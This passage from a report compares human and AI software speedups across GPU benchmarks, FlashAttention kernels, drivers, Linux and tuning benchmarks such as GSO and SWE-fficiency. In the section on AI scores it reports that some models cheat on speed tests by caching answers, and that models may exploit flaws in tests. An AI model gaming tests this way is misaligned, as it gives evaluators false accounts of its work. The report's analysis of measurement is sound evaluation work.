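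These comparisons can be noisy. ResNet-50's training time rose from 219 minutes in v1.0 to 233 in v1.1, then fell to 218 in v2.0. A company that reported only the last step could claim a 7% gain, although the time barely changed over the year.

NVIDIA's headlines are less reliable than its tables. In its post on v2.0, NVIDIA claims gains of "up to 2.1x" per chip since the debut, but the post's table gives 2.69x for BERT. For v1.1, NVIDIA lists gains of up to 2.1x per chip and up to 5.3x for its fastest results on large clusters. In a separate post, it says that A100 performance rose "over 5x" in 18 months, which fits only the cluster results. The cluster results also depend on how many GPUs NVIDIA used and how well they worked together, so the per-chip figures are a fairer measure of software gains.

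The H100 record supports the idea that new workloads bring further gains. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* reports, citing the company's own figures, that the chip's performance rose by between 7% on recommendation and 54% on object detection in its first seven months in MLPerf, up to April 2023. The 1.5x gain on Llama 2 70B came later, between about 18 and 30 months after the chip's debut, but the model was new to MLPerf when that period began.

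Training results are similar. Salvator reports in *Peak Training* that H100-generation chips became 1.3x as fast per GPU at training GPT-3 between the benchmark's introduction in June 2023 and November 2024. Although the chips were already two years old, they also became 26% faster at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B in the five months after MLPerf introduced that test.

The GB300's best reported inference gains also fell, from 2.77x in v6.0 to 1.6x in v6.1, but both figures are maximums and may come from different models. The latest training round does not settle the question, because NVIDIA's (2026) account of Training v6.1, published in November, is mainly about a new chip, Vera Rubin. It is 1.4x to 2x as fast per GPU as the GB300, but that gain compares different hardware.

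The next table collects the repeat results. It gives annual rates only for periods of about a year or more.

| Chip and task | Months | Gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100: five training benchmarks | 23 | 1.81x (geometric mean) | 1.36x |
| H100: first inference rounds | 7 | 1.07x to 1.54x | |
| H100 generation: GPT-3 training | 17 | 1.3x | 1.20x |
| H100: Llama 2 70B inference | 12 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
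| Blackwell: Llama 3.1 405B training, with new number format | 5 | 1.42x | |
| GB300: inference on two large models | 6 | 1.21x to 2.77x | |
| B200: Llama 3.1 8B inference | 6 | up to 1.09x | |
| GB300: DeepSeek-V3 training | 3 | 1.27x | |

The annual rates of 1.2x to 1.5x are well above the few percent a year that compilers deliver. They are probably higher than the typical gain across all GPU software, because manufacturers know in advance which models MLPerf will test, put large teams to work on them, and can choose which results to publicize. Mattson and colleagues tried to limit special tuning by requiring commercially available systems to use software that its makers support for general use, but this doesn't ensure that untested models get the same attention.

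AI-found speedups should be compared with human results on chips and models of similar age. If an AI system made a newly released model 1.5x as fast on a new chip in six months, it would match what NVIDIA and its partners regularly achieve. The same gain would be extraordinary for ResNet-50 on the A100 after two years of earlier optimization.

### FlashAttention, one kernel over four versions

MLPerf results combine hundreds of changes, so they are weak evidence of how much experts can improve a single kernel. FlashAttention, which calculates attention, has a clearer history. In attention, a model scores every token against the others, then uses exponentials to convert the scores to weights, a step called softmax. The standard method writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that table has 100 million entries for each of the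 model's many attention heads.

The first version of FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, processes the table of attention scores in small tiles that fit in the chip's fast internal memory and never writes out the whole table. On an A100, it calculated attention in the language model GPT-2 up to 7.6x as fast as a standard PyTorch implementation, a weak baseline because it ran attention as a series of separate kernels. The same paper also tested FlashAttention against a much stronger baseline, NVIDIA's own MLPerf v1.1 entry for BERT, and reduced the training time on eight A100s from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes, a 1.15x speedup. NVIDIA adopted a similar method for its H100 entry in v2.1, where it improved BERT's total training time by 8%.

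*FlashAttention-2* (2023) divides the work better among the GPU's processing units. It came about 14 months after the first version and was 1.7x to 3.0x as fast on the same A100. This is the series' clearest same-hardware gain, because the first version had been written for that chip. The new kernel was 3x to 10x as fast as standard PyTorch attention, so the choice of baseline alone could more than triple the reported speedup. In complete training runs of GPT-style models, it was at most 1.3x as fast as the first version.

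FlashAttention-2 also predicted that new instructions on the H100 would allow another 1.5x to 2x speedup. FlashAttention-3, published a year later, ran 1.5x to 2x faster than FlashAttention-2 on that chip. The older kernel had used only about 35% of the H100's peak arithmetic rate, because its design suited the A100. Much of the gain therefore came from adapting the kernel to a chip already on sale, and the experts knew roughly how large the speedup could be before they did the work.

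FlashAttention-4 followed in 2026 for the B200 and was up to 1.3x as fast as NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), a study of 4-bit attention, the B200 multiplies matrices roughly twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster, so softmax is now as much of a bottleneck as the multiplications. FlashAttention-4 calculates some exponentials with ordinary arithmetic instead of the chip's special unit. It also overlaps softmax with the multiplications and skips some of the rescaling that earlier versions performed after every tile, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

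Exponentials also limit the gains from lower-precision arithmetic. The kernel in *Attn-QAT* extends FlashAttention-4 with 4-bit multiplications, which the B200 can perform four times as fast as 16-bit ones. The speedup was at most 1.3x on the B200 but up to 1.74x on the B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast.

By October 2026, the remaining gains were small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) presents a kernel called TLX Attention that was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases on the B200. The gain was 11.7% when every token attends to every other, and 3.1% with causal attention, where each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. On the forward pass of causal attention, TLX Attention was 1.5% slower.

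| Kernel | Chip | Baseline | Speedup | Highest share of peak arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | standard PyTorch attention | up to 7.6x | about 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | FlashAttention | 1.7x to 3.0x | 73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | FlashAttention-2 | 1.5x to 2.0x | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | cuDNN | up to 1.3x | 71% |
| TLX Attention (2026) | B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1.07x on average | 79% |

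These speedups can't be multiplied into a total, because the chip and the baseline change from row to row. The last column explains much of the pattern. On each chip, experts have raised the speed of attention kernels to between 70% and 80% of the peak rate, and a new chip then restores some of the headroom. TLX Attention reaches at most 1,787 trillion operations per second, on texts of 32,768 tokens, while the B200's peak is 2,250 trillion. A kernel doing the same 16-bit arithmetic could be at most 1.26x as fast as that, so a reported 2x speedup would point to a measurement error or a change in the calculation.

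## How much do drivers and operating systems gain from updates?

Updates to drivers and operating systems can also make programs run faster on an unchanged machine. Manufacturers often advertise that a new graphics driver speeds up a single game by 80% or more, but independent testers who average over about 15 games usually find gains of 10% or less. Operating system updates are less predictable because new versions add features and security checks that take time. Many basic operations in Linux became slower between 2011 and 2018.

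### What a graphics driver does

A game describes each frame through calls to a programming interface such as DirectX, OpenGL or Vulkan. The driver, which runs on the computer's main processor (the CPU), translates those calls into commands for the particular graphics card. It also compiles shaders, the small programs that calculate shapes and colors on the screen, and manages the card's memory. The card sits idle if the driver translates too slowly, and does unnecessary work if the driver compiles a shader badly.

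DirectX 9, DirectX 11 and OpenGL leave most decisions about memory and timing to the driver, while the newer DirectX 12 and Vulkan leave many of them to the game's developers. The driver therefore has more influence on the speed of older games. A company that has sold graphics cards for decades has already tuned its driver for thousands of those games, but a newcomer still has most of that work to do. New drivers therefore have more room for speedups, as new GPU computing libraries do for the same reason.

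Testers usually measure frames per second, and the speedup is the new frame rate divided by the old one. Many also report the frame rate during the slowest 1% of frames, because a game with a high average can still stutter.

### Intel's new driver

Intel launched its Arc A750 and A770 cards in October 2022 with a driver that suited DirectX 12 and Vulkan. The driver ran DirectX 9 games by converting their calls to DirectX 12, which often caused stutter. For DirectX 11, it used an older Intel design that, TechSpot reports, moved as much work as possible to the CPU. That makes sense for a weak graphics chip built into a processor, but it can hold back a separate card.

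Less than two months after the launch, Intel's *Upward Trajectory* reported speedups of up to 1.8x on the A770, based on six popular DirectX 9 games. Intel later claimed an average DirectX 9 gain of 43% on the A750. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Arc Graphics Performance Revisited* (2023) compared the launch driver with one from February 2023 on four Arc cards and 15 games, most of which used interfaces newer than DirectX 9. At 1080p and the highest quality settings, the overall gain was 5–10%, or 3–6% without the two DirectX 9 games.

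Mass Effect 2 became 1.4x to 1.9x as fast at 1080p, depending on the card, while Counter-Strike: Global Offensive hardly changed on the 16 GB A770. Yet Intel had named Counter-Strike as one of the games that gained most. Tom's Hardware suggests that the choice of map or a slower CPU could explain the difference. Its method may also have hidden some of the gain, because it reported the median of five runs, and with the old driver the first runs of Counter-Strike were often poor and later ones better. A tester who reported only the first run could have found a much larger speedup.

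In August 2023, Intel (2023) reported an average DirectX 11 gain of 19% on the A750 in games it had chosen. According to Overclock3D's *Huge Progress*, the gains ranged from 5% to 33%, and the slowest frames improved by 9% to 45%. Jon Peddie Research reports that Intel attributed the improvement to a redesigned driver that divides its work among several CPU threads.

Some games gained much more. Warframe's frame rate rose from 159 to 250 frames per second on the A750, a 1.57x speedup, according to HotHardware's *Intel Updates Arc Alchemist With Big Driver Gains*. igor'sLAB reports a gain of up to 313% in Assassin's Creed Unity, or 4.1x. Such a large gain from a driver alone mainly shows how badly the earlier driver handled that game.

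### Neglected code and new features

AMD had been making graphics drivers for many years by 2022, but its OpenGL code was still so slow that an update could nearly double an old card's speed in Minecraft. The company released a rewritten DirectX 11 driver in May of that year and a revised OpenGL driver in July. It advertised OpenGL gains of up to 92%. The release notes, reproduced by TechPowerUp (2022), list a gain of up to 79% for Minecraft on a high-end card. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon RX 580 Nearly Doubles Minecraft Performance With New Driver* describes an outside test with a similar gain on a card from 2017.

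HotHardware's *AMD Adrenalin 22.7.1 Driver Performance Test* compared the July driver with one from March on a Radeon RX 6800 XT. Every program improved. The OpenGL programs gained most, especially in their slowest frames. Gains in the other programs were typically about 4% to 8%, though the military game ARMA III gained more. HotHardware gives no average across the programs.

The new OpenGL driver also supported fewer extensions, which are optional features that programs can use. Geeks3D's *AMD Radeon Adrenalin 22.7.1 OpenGL Changes Tested* (2022) counted 273, compared with 331 in the previous version. A program that relied on a missing extension might lose a feature or stop working, which frame rates don't measure.

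Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers used mainly on Linux, has made its largest recent gains in ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light. GamingOnLinux (2026) published one user's results for four ray-traced games before and after a change to RADV, Mesa's Vulkan driver for AMD cards. The speedups ranged from 1.24x to 1.75x, with a geometric mean of 1.44x, but the user did not list the computer's specifications or game settings. An earlier RADV update tripled the speed of ray tracing in Hitman III but added only 5 frames per second in Control, according to TweakTown's *Mesa's Radeon Vulkan RADV driver for ray-tracing updated*.

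Ordinary graphics performance in Mesa has changed much less. Phoronix's *The Significant Performance Gains For Radeon RADV Ray-Tracing Performance In 2025* (2025) found that ray tracing on AMD's RX 9000 cards improved considerably during their first year, while conventional OpenGL and Vulkan performance stayed largely stable. Mesa had supported those cards well from the start. Phoronix's *Linux 7.1 + Mesa 26.1 Performance With The Radeon RX 9070 GRE* (June 2026) again reported little improvement from the newest versions of Linux and Mesa.

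### A 9% gain that other testers could not find

About four months after AMD launched the Radeon RX 9070 XT in March 2025, TechSpot published a retest of 16 games by Hardware Unboxed. The card was on average 9% faster than in their original review at 1440p and 4% faster at 4K. The largest gain was 27%, in Marvel's Spider-Man Remastered. At 4K, performance did not change in seven of the games. The card has more pixels to calculate at that resolution, so the driver is less likely to limit its speed. Intel's gains in Mass Effect 2 also shrank at 4K, to between 10% and 35%.

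The reviewers retested NVIDIA's competing RTX 5070 Ti as a control. They reasoned that game updates would probably speed up both cards, while a better AMD driver would help only the AMD card. The NVIDIA card gained just 2.5% at 1440p, so most of the AMD card's gain seemed to come from its driver.

Two other groups of testers then ran the launch driver and the new driver side by side and found little or no improvement in most of the same games, including Spider-Man, as Khan reports in *Hardware Unboxed Clarifies That Its New RX 9070 XT Testing Was More ...*. Some testers had found gains similar to the original 9%. Hardware Unboxed replied that it should have described its results as a comparison of old and new data, not of old and new drivers, because Windows and the games had changed too. The NVIDIA card was an imperfect control, because a Windows update can affect two manufacturers' cards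 differently.

Tom's Hardware had the same problem earlier, when it tested Intel's cards. The first version of its article reported that the cards had become about 7% slower since launch, but the slowdown came from a Windows security feature that someone had switched back on between the two rounds of tests. Testers can avoid such errors by reinstalling the old driver and running both versions on the same day with the same settings.

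NVIDIA's driver 616.56, released on August 26, 2026, is an example of an update with both gains and losses. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest 616.56 driver reportedly delivers up to an 8.1% performance improvement* (2026) reports that the largest gain, 8.1%, came in path tracing, a demanding form of ray tracing, and that NVIDIA's release notes did not mention it. Schroth's *GeForce 616.56 Is the Fastest Driver in Months* (2026) reports that users found two new faults in the driver within days.

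The table sets the average gains beside the maximums. Most of the comparisons cover only a few months, so it gives no annual rates.

| Update | Who measured it | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Arc, DirectX 9 | Intel | 1.43x (A750) | 1.8x (A770) |
| Intel Arc, 15 games at 1080p | Tom's Hardware | 1.05x to 1.10x | 1.9x |
| Intel Arc, selected DirectX 11 games | Intel | 1.19x | 1.33x |
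| AMD, new OpenGL driver | AMD | not given | 1.92x |
| Mesa RADV, four ray-traced games | a user, via GamingOnLinux | 1.44x | 1.75x |
| AMD RX 9070 XT, 16 games at 1440p (driver, Windows and game updates) | TechSpot | 1.09x | 1.27x |
| NVIDIA RTX 5070 Ti, same test | TechSpot | 1.025x | 1.64x |
| NVIDIA driver 616.56 | reported by TweakTown | not given | 1.08x |

### Linux became slower at many basic tasks

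The most thorough study of an operating system's speed over time found mostly losses. In *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) timed 13 basic operations that programs request from Linux, such as reading a file, sending a message and starting a new process. They chose the operations that took the most time in a set of popular programs. They tested versions 3.0 to 4.20, released over about seven years, on one Intel server. The paper's text gives the number of versions as 36, but its main chart and their conference slides show 41.

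By version 4.20, 75% of the operations were slower than in version 3.0, most of them by at least 50%. Compared with version 4.0, released about four years earlier, every operation had slowed except writing large files and releasing large blocks of memory. Small Datum's *Linux syscall performance regressions explained* (2019), a database engineer's commentary on the study, notes that speed mostly improved up to version 4.0 and worsened from version 4.7 as developers added security changes.

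Ren and colleagues traced the major slowdowns to 11 changes: four security measures, four new features and three poor configurations. One security measure protects against Meltdown, a processor flaw that lets a program read the operating system's private memory. Linux now switches to a different map of memory whenever a program calls the operating system, and switches back afterwards. The switching lengthened each round trip from under 100 processor cycles to at least 400, and slowed the tests by 22% on average.

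The most widespread slowdown came from a debugging feature that developers mistakenly left on in Linux 3.10 and again in versions 3.12 to 3.15, which made Linux do unnecessary bookkeeping on every call. The tests took 50% longer on average, and a complete fix took 11 months.

Some of the lost speed was easy to recover. Users could disable eight of the 11 changes through configuration and the other three with simple patches. With all 11 disabled, the database Redis ran up to 56% faster, and the web servers Apache and Nginx ran up to 33% and 34% faster. The average gains across all versions were 19% for Redis, 6.5% for Apache and 10% for Nginx. Part of that speed came from giving up security, so an AI system that gained speed by doing the same would not have made Linux more efficient.

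The study tested only Intel processors. AMD's were not vulnerable to Meltdown, so the losses may be smaller on AMD machines. The study also understates the slowdown after version 3.0, because it ran the oldest versions of Linux on a server newer than they were. Those versions did not support some of the server's power-saving modes, so version 3.0 ran slower than it would have on a machine of its own time. Version 3.9 added that support, which made the tests 21% faster on average.

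Ren and colleagues report that Google had more than 100 engineers tuning its own version of Linux, and that tuning each new release could take them 6 to 18 months. The main Linux project released a new version every two or three months, which left no time for systematic tuning.

### Repairs and net gains

A list of Linux's successful optimizations would overstate its overall progress. Version 3.9 brought the 21% gain from power-saving modes, and version 3.17 cut one feature's overhead for releasing large blocks of memory from 81% to 9%, but most operations were slower by version 4.20. A base rate for whole-system improvement therefore has to subtract regressions, which are the slowdowns that updates introduce. Compilers have regressions too, but these usually affect a minority of programs.

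A gain that only undoes an earlier slowdown is a repair. The operation *select* checks which connections have data waiting. A fix for Spectre, another processor flaw, made it take 68% longer. Ren and colleagues wrote a patch that kept the protection but reduced the slowdown to 5.7%. Their patch made *select* 1.59x as fast as it was just before the patch, but still only 0.95x as fast as before the Spectre fix.

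The RTX 5070 Ti's largest gain also came from a repair, when NVIDIA fixed a known driver fault and the card's frame rate in Space Marine 2 rose from 44 to 72. That result alone would raise the geometric mean of 16 games by 3.1%, more than the card's average gain of 2.5%, so the other 15 games showed no gain on average.

Repairs can be valuable to users, but they belong in a separate reference class because they are usually easier to find. An earlier version already ran at the higher speed, so engineers know it is possible, and they can test the versions in between until they find the change that caused the slowdown. Intel's DirectX 9 gains belong with other improvements to young software, not with repairs, because Arc cards had never run those games faster before.

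Net rates can also make an AI system look too good. A year of Linux releases includes slowdowns from new features and security fixes, while an AI system that only optimizes existing code has no such slowdowns to offset its gains. It is fairer to compare a single AI-written patch with single patches by people, after subtracting any slowdowns each patch causes elsewhere.

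## How large are the gains when people tune a single program?

An engineer who tunes one program can rewrite it in another language, change its algorithm or store its data differently, none of which a compiler update can do. The gains range from a few percent to more than 60,000x, depending mostly on how slow the program was at the start.

### From plain Python to tuned C

The best-known example of a huge gain comes from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), in which Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core Intel machine. Their first program, written in plain Python, took about seven hours. After six steps of improvement, it took 0.41 seconds. All seven versions perform the same roughly 137 billion additions and multiplications, so the whole gain comes from doing that arithmetic in a way that suits the machine.

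| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python | Gain remaining to the last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | | 1x | 62,806x |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8x | 11x | about 5,800x |
| C | 543 | 4.4x | 47x | about 1,300x |
| C with parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8x | 366x | about 170x |
| plus divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4x | 6,727x | 9.3x |
| plus vectorization | 1.10 | 3.5x | 23,224x | 2.7x |
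| plus hand-chosen vector instructions | 0.41 | 2.7x | 62,806x | |

Python is slow here because its interpreter checks the type of each value at every operation, while Java and C programs run as compiled machine code. The parallel loops spread the work across the 18 cores. Divide and conquer splits the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast cache memory. The compiler vectorized the code, but in the last step the programmers chose the vector instructions themselves.

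The speedup from each step depends on the order of the steps. Running parallel loops on 18 cores gave only a 7.8x speedup, probably because the cores spent much of their time waiting for data from main memory. The next step, splitting the matrices into blocks, reduced that waiting. If the programmers had done this first, the parallel loops would probably have gained more and the blocks less.

The last column shows how much the reported speedup depends on the starting point. An engineer who began with the C program could report a speedup of 1,300x, while one who began with the vectorized version could report 2.7x for the same final code. That code runs at about 40% of the machine's peak arithmetic rate, so any further speedup on that machine is limited to about 2.5x unless someone finds a method that needs less arithmetic.

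Few Python programmers would multiply large matrices with loops, because the NumPy library already contains tuned code for it. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a quick test with matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, in which Python loops took 130 to 140 seconds and a NumPy call took about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of more than 3,000x. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says such tests give "very exaggerated results" because plain Python is so badly suited to the problem. An AI system that replaced such a loop with a NumPy call would get a huge speedup with very little engineering.

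### Merged patches in widely used libraries

Most tuning starts from code that people already use and have improved before. Open-source projects record this work by storing the code before and after every accepted change. Researchers have built benchmarks for AI coding agents from these records, and each benchmark also contains a sample of human speedups.

For *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) started with 96,457 pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. They kept changes that mentioned performance, did not alter the tests, and affected code that existing tests covered. For the 1,041 that remained, they wrote short workload scripts to expose the speedup, and 498 showed a clear and repeatable gain. The largest human speedup was 249,000x, but the harmonic mean, which very large values barely affect, was 2.64x.

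Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, chose 102 changes from ten projects. They used a language model to find performance-related changes and write tests for them, ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and then selected difficult and varied cases by hand. The median change edited 108 lines.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the human patches from SWE-fficiency and GSO on four types of cloud machine. The median patch cut running time by 56% in SWE-fficiency (a 2.3x speedup) and 54% in GSO (2.2x). Some gains depended on the hardware. Only 39 of the 102 GSO patches met the benchmark's standard for a speedup, usually at least 1.2x on every test, in all runs on all four machines. In SWE-fficiency, which has a looser standard, 411 of 498 did.

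Expert maintainers have not tuned every function in a large library equally, so a median gain of more than 2x is less surprising than it may seem. One pandas patch made a workload 20.5x as fast by avoiding a conversion to a slow general-purpose data type. Another, to a function that turns a column of data into a dictionary, produced a 1.38x speedup.

### The same kind of patch on a different workload

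The speedup depends as much on the choice of workload as on the patch. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also began with about 100,000 pull requests to popular Python projects, but its 140 human patches reduced running time by only 10.9% on average, a speedup of 1.12x. The largest reduction was 87.8%, or 8.2x.

He and colleagues timed the projects' existing unit tests instead of writing new workloads. These tests check that the code gives correct results, and they took an average of 0.28 seconds each. The reported figure was deliberately cautious: the largest gain that a statistical test would support. When Chen and colleagues reran the 140 patches, the median change in running time was 0.03%, and only 11 patches met the benchmark's standard in every run.

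The SWE-fficiency scripts concentrate on the operation that a patch improves, while a unit test may spend little of its time on it. Neither measures what a typical user gains. Someone who often runs the slow operation may see the full speedup, but most users of the library may notice nothing, and a few may see slower performance. Ma and colleagues mention a NumPy patch that sped up work on small arrays but added overhead for large ones. NumPy's developers accepted it because small arrays are a common bottleneck.

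An AI-written patch that doubles the speed of one chosen pandas workload is close to the median human patch in SWE-fficiency. The same gain on the library's existing tests would be far above the human average of 1.12x in SWE-Perf, but below the best human patch in that benchmark.

### Contest programs

Programs from coding contests are less polished than library code. For *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of successive C++ solutions that the same programmer had submitted to the same problem. They kept a pair only if the later program was correct and took at least 10% less time. Their data set, PIE, has a test set of 978 pairs from 41 problems.

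The average human speedup was 3.66x. Comparing each slow program with the fastest solution anyone submitted to that problem raises the average to 9.56x. Much of the difference comes from choosing the best of many people's work. A contestant may also stop once a program is fast enough to pass.

Shypula and colleagues measured time on a simulated processor because ordinary timing was too noisy. When they used a standard timing tool to compare 500 programs with identical copies, the copies appeared to be 1.12x as fast on average.

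### Failed attempts are missing

Like release notes, all of these human figures cover only successful attempts, because abandoned ones leave no pull request. The researchers then filtered out many of the small gains. The median merged patch halves the running time of its workload, but if engineers abandoned one attempt for every patch they merged, the median attempt would gain little or nothing. Nobody knows the real ratio of abandoned to merged attempts, and the benchmarks do not record how many hours each patch took.

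The filtering in SWE-Perf also suggests that many apparent gains are not real. In the first round of three runs, 1,696 pull requests seemed to cut the time of at least one test by more than 30%. Only 140 passed a stricter check with 20 runs.

This selection makes people look better in comparisons with AI, because a benchmark counts every AI attempt but only the human successes. But it also makes the tasks easier for AI, because each one is known to have a solution. The agent receives the slow workload or the functions to improve, whereas an engineer often has to find the bottleneck first and may discover that it can't be fixed.

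### How AI systems score on the same tasks

An AI agent passes a GSO task if its patch is correct and reaches at least 95% of the human speedup in a single attempt. In May 2025, every model that Shetty and colleagues tested passed fewer than 5% of the tasks. Later that year, GSO (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Chen and colleagues give a score of 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best score today is probably higher.

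Two problems make these scores harder to interpret. Some models cheat on the speed tests, for example by storing answers and reusing them, and GSO now lists a separate score that penalizes the cheating it detects. The human patches are also public, so newer models may have seen them during training. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that low scores made this unlikely, but the best score is now more than eight times as high, which weakens their argument.

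SWE-fficiency divides the AI system's speedup by the human speedup on each task and combines these ratios with a harmonic mean. Claude Opus 4.6 had a median ratio of 1.006 and beat the human patch on 258 of the 498 tasks. Its overall score of 0.155 therefore doesn't mean that it typically achieved about a sixth of the human speedup.

The low score comes from a few failures. The benchmark counts an incorrect patch as no speedup, so if the human patch made the code 1,000 times faster, the AI system's ratio for that task is 0.001, the lowest allowed. The harmonic mean weights such low values heavily. An agent that exactly matched the human patch on 497 tasks and failed on that one would score 0.33. For the eight AI systems that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks carried 59% to 83% of the total weight.

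The two benchmarks therefore rank those eight systems differently, with GPT-5 second on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO. GSO is the better guide to how often an agent matches a human patch, while SWE-fficiency's official score mainly measures how badly an agent does on its worst tasks.

Choosing the best patch from several agents works much better than relying on one. Chen and colleagues compared the best of ten AI submissions with the human patch on the 450 tasks from both benchmarks whose human patches remained valid on every machine. The best AI patch matched or beat the human one on 384 tasks (85%) and was faster than the original code on all but one of the 450. On the 66 tasks where it fell short of the human patch, it typically reached 85% to 88% of the human speedup. These results show what a team could get by running ten agents and keeping the fastest correct patch, so they should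 not be compared with a single human attempt.

The AI results on the other two data sets come from much older models. On SWE-Perf, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reduced running time by 2.3%, compared with 10.9% for the human patches. On PIE, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the human examples sped programs up by 6.86x on average, almost twice the average human gain, but that figure counts only the fastest correct result from eight attempts at each program. With 40 attempts, it averaged 9.64x, just above the 9.56x of the fastest human solutions.

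### Small gains across a data center

Large companies can save a lot of computing power through changes that hardly affect the speed of any one program. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to find and fix inefficient C++ code. It searches for patterns that engineers have fixed before, such as copying data unnecessarily or repeatedly expanding a list's memory when the program could reserve enough space at the start. Profiling data from Google's machines shows which functions use enough processor time to be worth fixing. A language model writes the change, automated tests check it, and an engineer reviews it.

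Google accepted more than 6,400 of these changes and later reversed fewer than 0.5% of them. Together they saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. The paper does not give the size of Google's fleet, so we cannot convert the saving into a percentage. Ma and colleagues cite another Google project in which software alone made a 10% difference to throughput on heavily used machines.

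Such small changes can add up. Suppose a function takes 0.1% of a program's processor time, the smallest share that ECO normally considers, and an engineer makes it twice as fast. The program then uses 0.05% less processor time, which a benchmark of the whole program would probably not detect. But if the program runs on 100,000 cores, the change saves 50 of them, and 6,400 such changes would save 320,000.

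The individual changes were not impressive by human standards. An expert sped up three small test programs by 3.59x, 1.82x and 1.22x by hand, while the median AI edit ranged from no speedup to 1.22x, depending on the program and the prompt. That test used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model that is now very old. The system's advantage was that it could examine far more code than engineers had time for.

ECO also recorded its failures, which the open-source benchmarks do not, so it shows differences in difficulty that a list of accepted changes would hide. Reviewers approved, without requesting changes, about 40% of the edits that removed unnecessary copies, 41% of those that reserved memory, and only 5% of those that removed repeated searches of the same data structure. The last rate was so low because those edits required the model to understand much more of the surrounding code.

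### Fifty-fold progress in solvers

Experts can sometimes keep making large gains on software they have already tuned for years, as they have with mixed-integer programming solvers. These solvers look for the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to each route. Airlines, factories and power companies pay for faster solvers, so several firms compete to improve them.

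Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from 2001 and 2020. They estimated that better software made solvers about 50x as fast on mixed-integer problems, where some variables must be whole numbers, and that better hardware contributed another 20x. Over 19 years, that software gain is 1.23x a year, or a doubling every 3.4 years. Solvers for linear programming, a simpler problem without the whole-number requirement, gained about 9x from software, or 1.12x a year. Both rates are well above the few percent a year that new compilers usually deliver.

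Claimed solver speedups often include gains from faster hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s from software and hardware together. Koch and colleagues estimate that software contributed only 50x and hardware 20x, which multiply to 1,000x, the bottom of that range.

Solvers can keep improving for so long because they search through a huge number of possible solutions. A better rule for discarding bad candidates can remove most of the search, and developers have combined many such rules over the years. Matrix multiplication offers less room to skip work, since any practical method has to do a large and fairly predictable amount of arithmetic. Once a program does that arithmetic at close to the machine's peak rate, it can't get much faster.

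The solver averages cover a very wide spread of speedups and leave out some of the progress. Old solvers could not solve many problems that modern ones finish in seconds, so no speedup can be calculated for those problems. A test that stops slow runs at a time limit also makes the old solver look faster than it was. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes this effect in a separate 21-year record of commercial solvers, which improved faster than Moore's Law on fixed hardware. It also notes that the head of the solver company Gurobi designed that benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

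*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment that compared the effects of better software and better hardware on SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

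The table groups the human gains by starting point. The solver gains took two decades, so they are not directly comparable to the gain from a single patch.

| Starting point | Case | Human speedup | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned script | Leiserson and colleagues: Python loops to tuned C | 62,806x | one example, on 18 cores |
| Untuned script | *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*: Python loops to NumPy | over 3,000x | one quick test |
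| Untuned script | Shypula and colleagues: contest programs | 3.66x on average | only pairs that saved at least 10% |
| Ordinary production code | Ma and colleagues: SWE-fficiency | 2.64x (harmonic mean), 2.3x (median) | merged patches, on workloads written to show the gain |
| Ordinary production code | Shetty and colleagues: GSO | 2.2x (median) | merged patches, chosen partly for difficulty |
| Ordinary production code | He and colleagues: SWE-Perf | 1.12x on average | merged patches, on existing unit tests |
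| Expert-tuned library | Koch and colleagues: mixed-integer solvers | about 50x, or 1.23x a year | 19 years of work by competing firms |
| Expert-tuned library | Koch and colleagues: linear-programming solvers | about 9x, or 1.12x a year | the same 19 years |
| Expert-tuned library | TLX Attention over FlashAttention-4 | 1.07x on average | one new GPU kernel |

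## What makes a measured speedup larger than the real one?

Many reported speedups shrink or disappear when someone repeats the measurement more carefully. In a rerun of the human patches in SWE-Perf, for example, the median patch made almost no difference. Measurements of AI-written code are open to the same errors, and two become more likely. A language model may write code that exploits a flaw in the test, and people may report only the fastest of the hundreds of candidates it can produce.

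### Slow baselines

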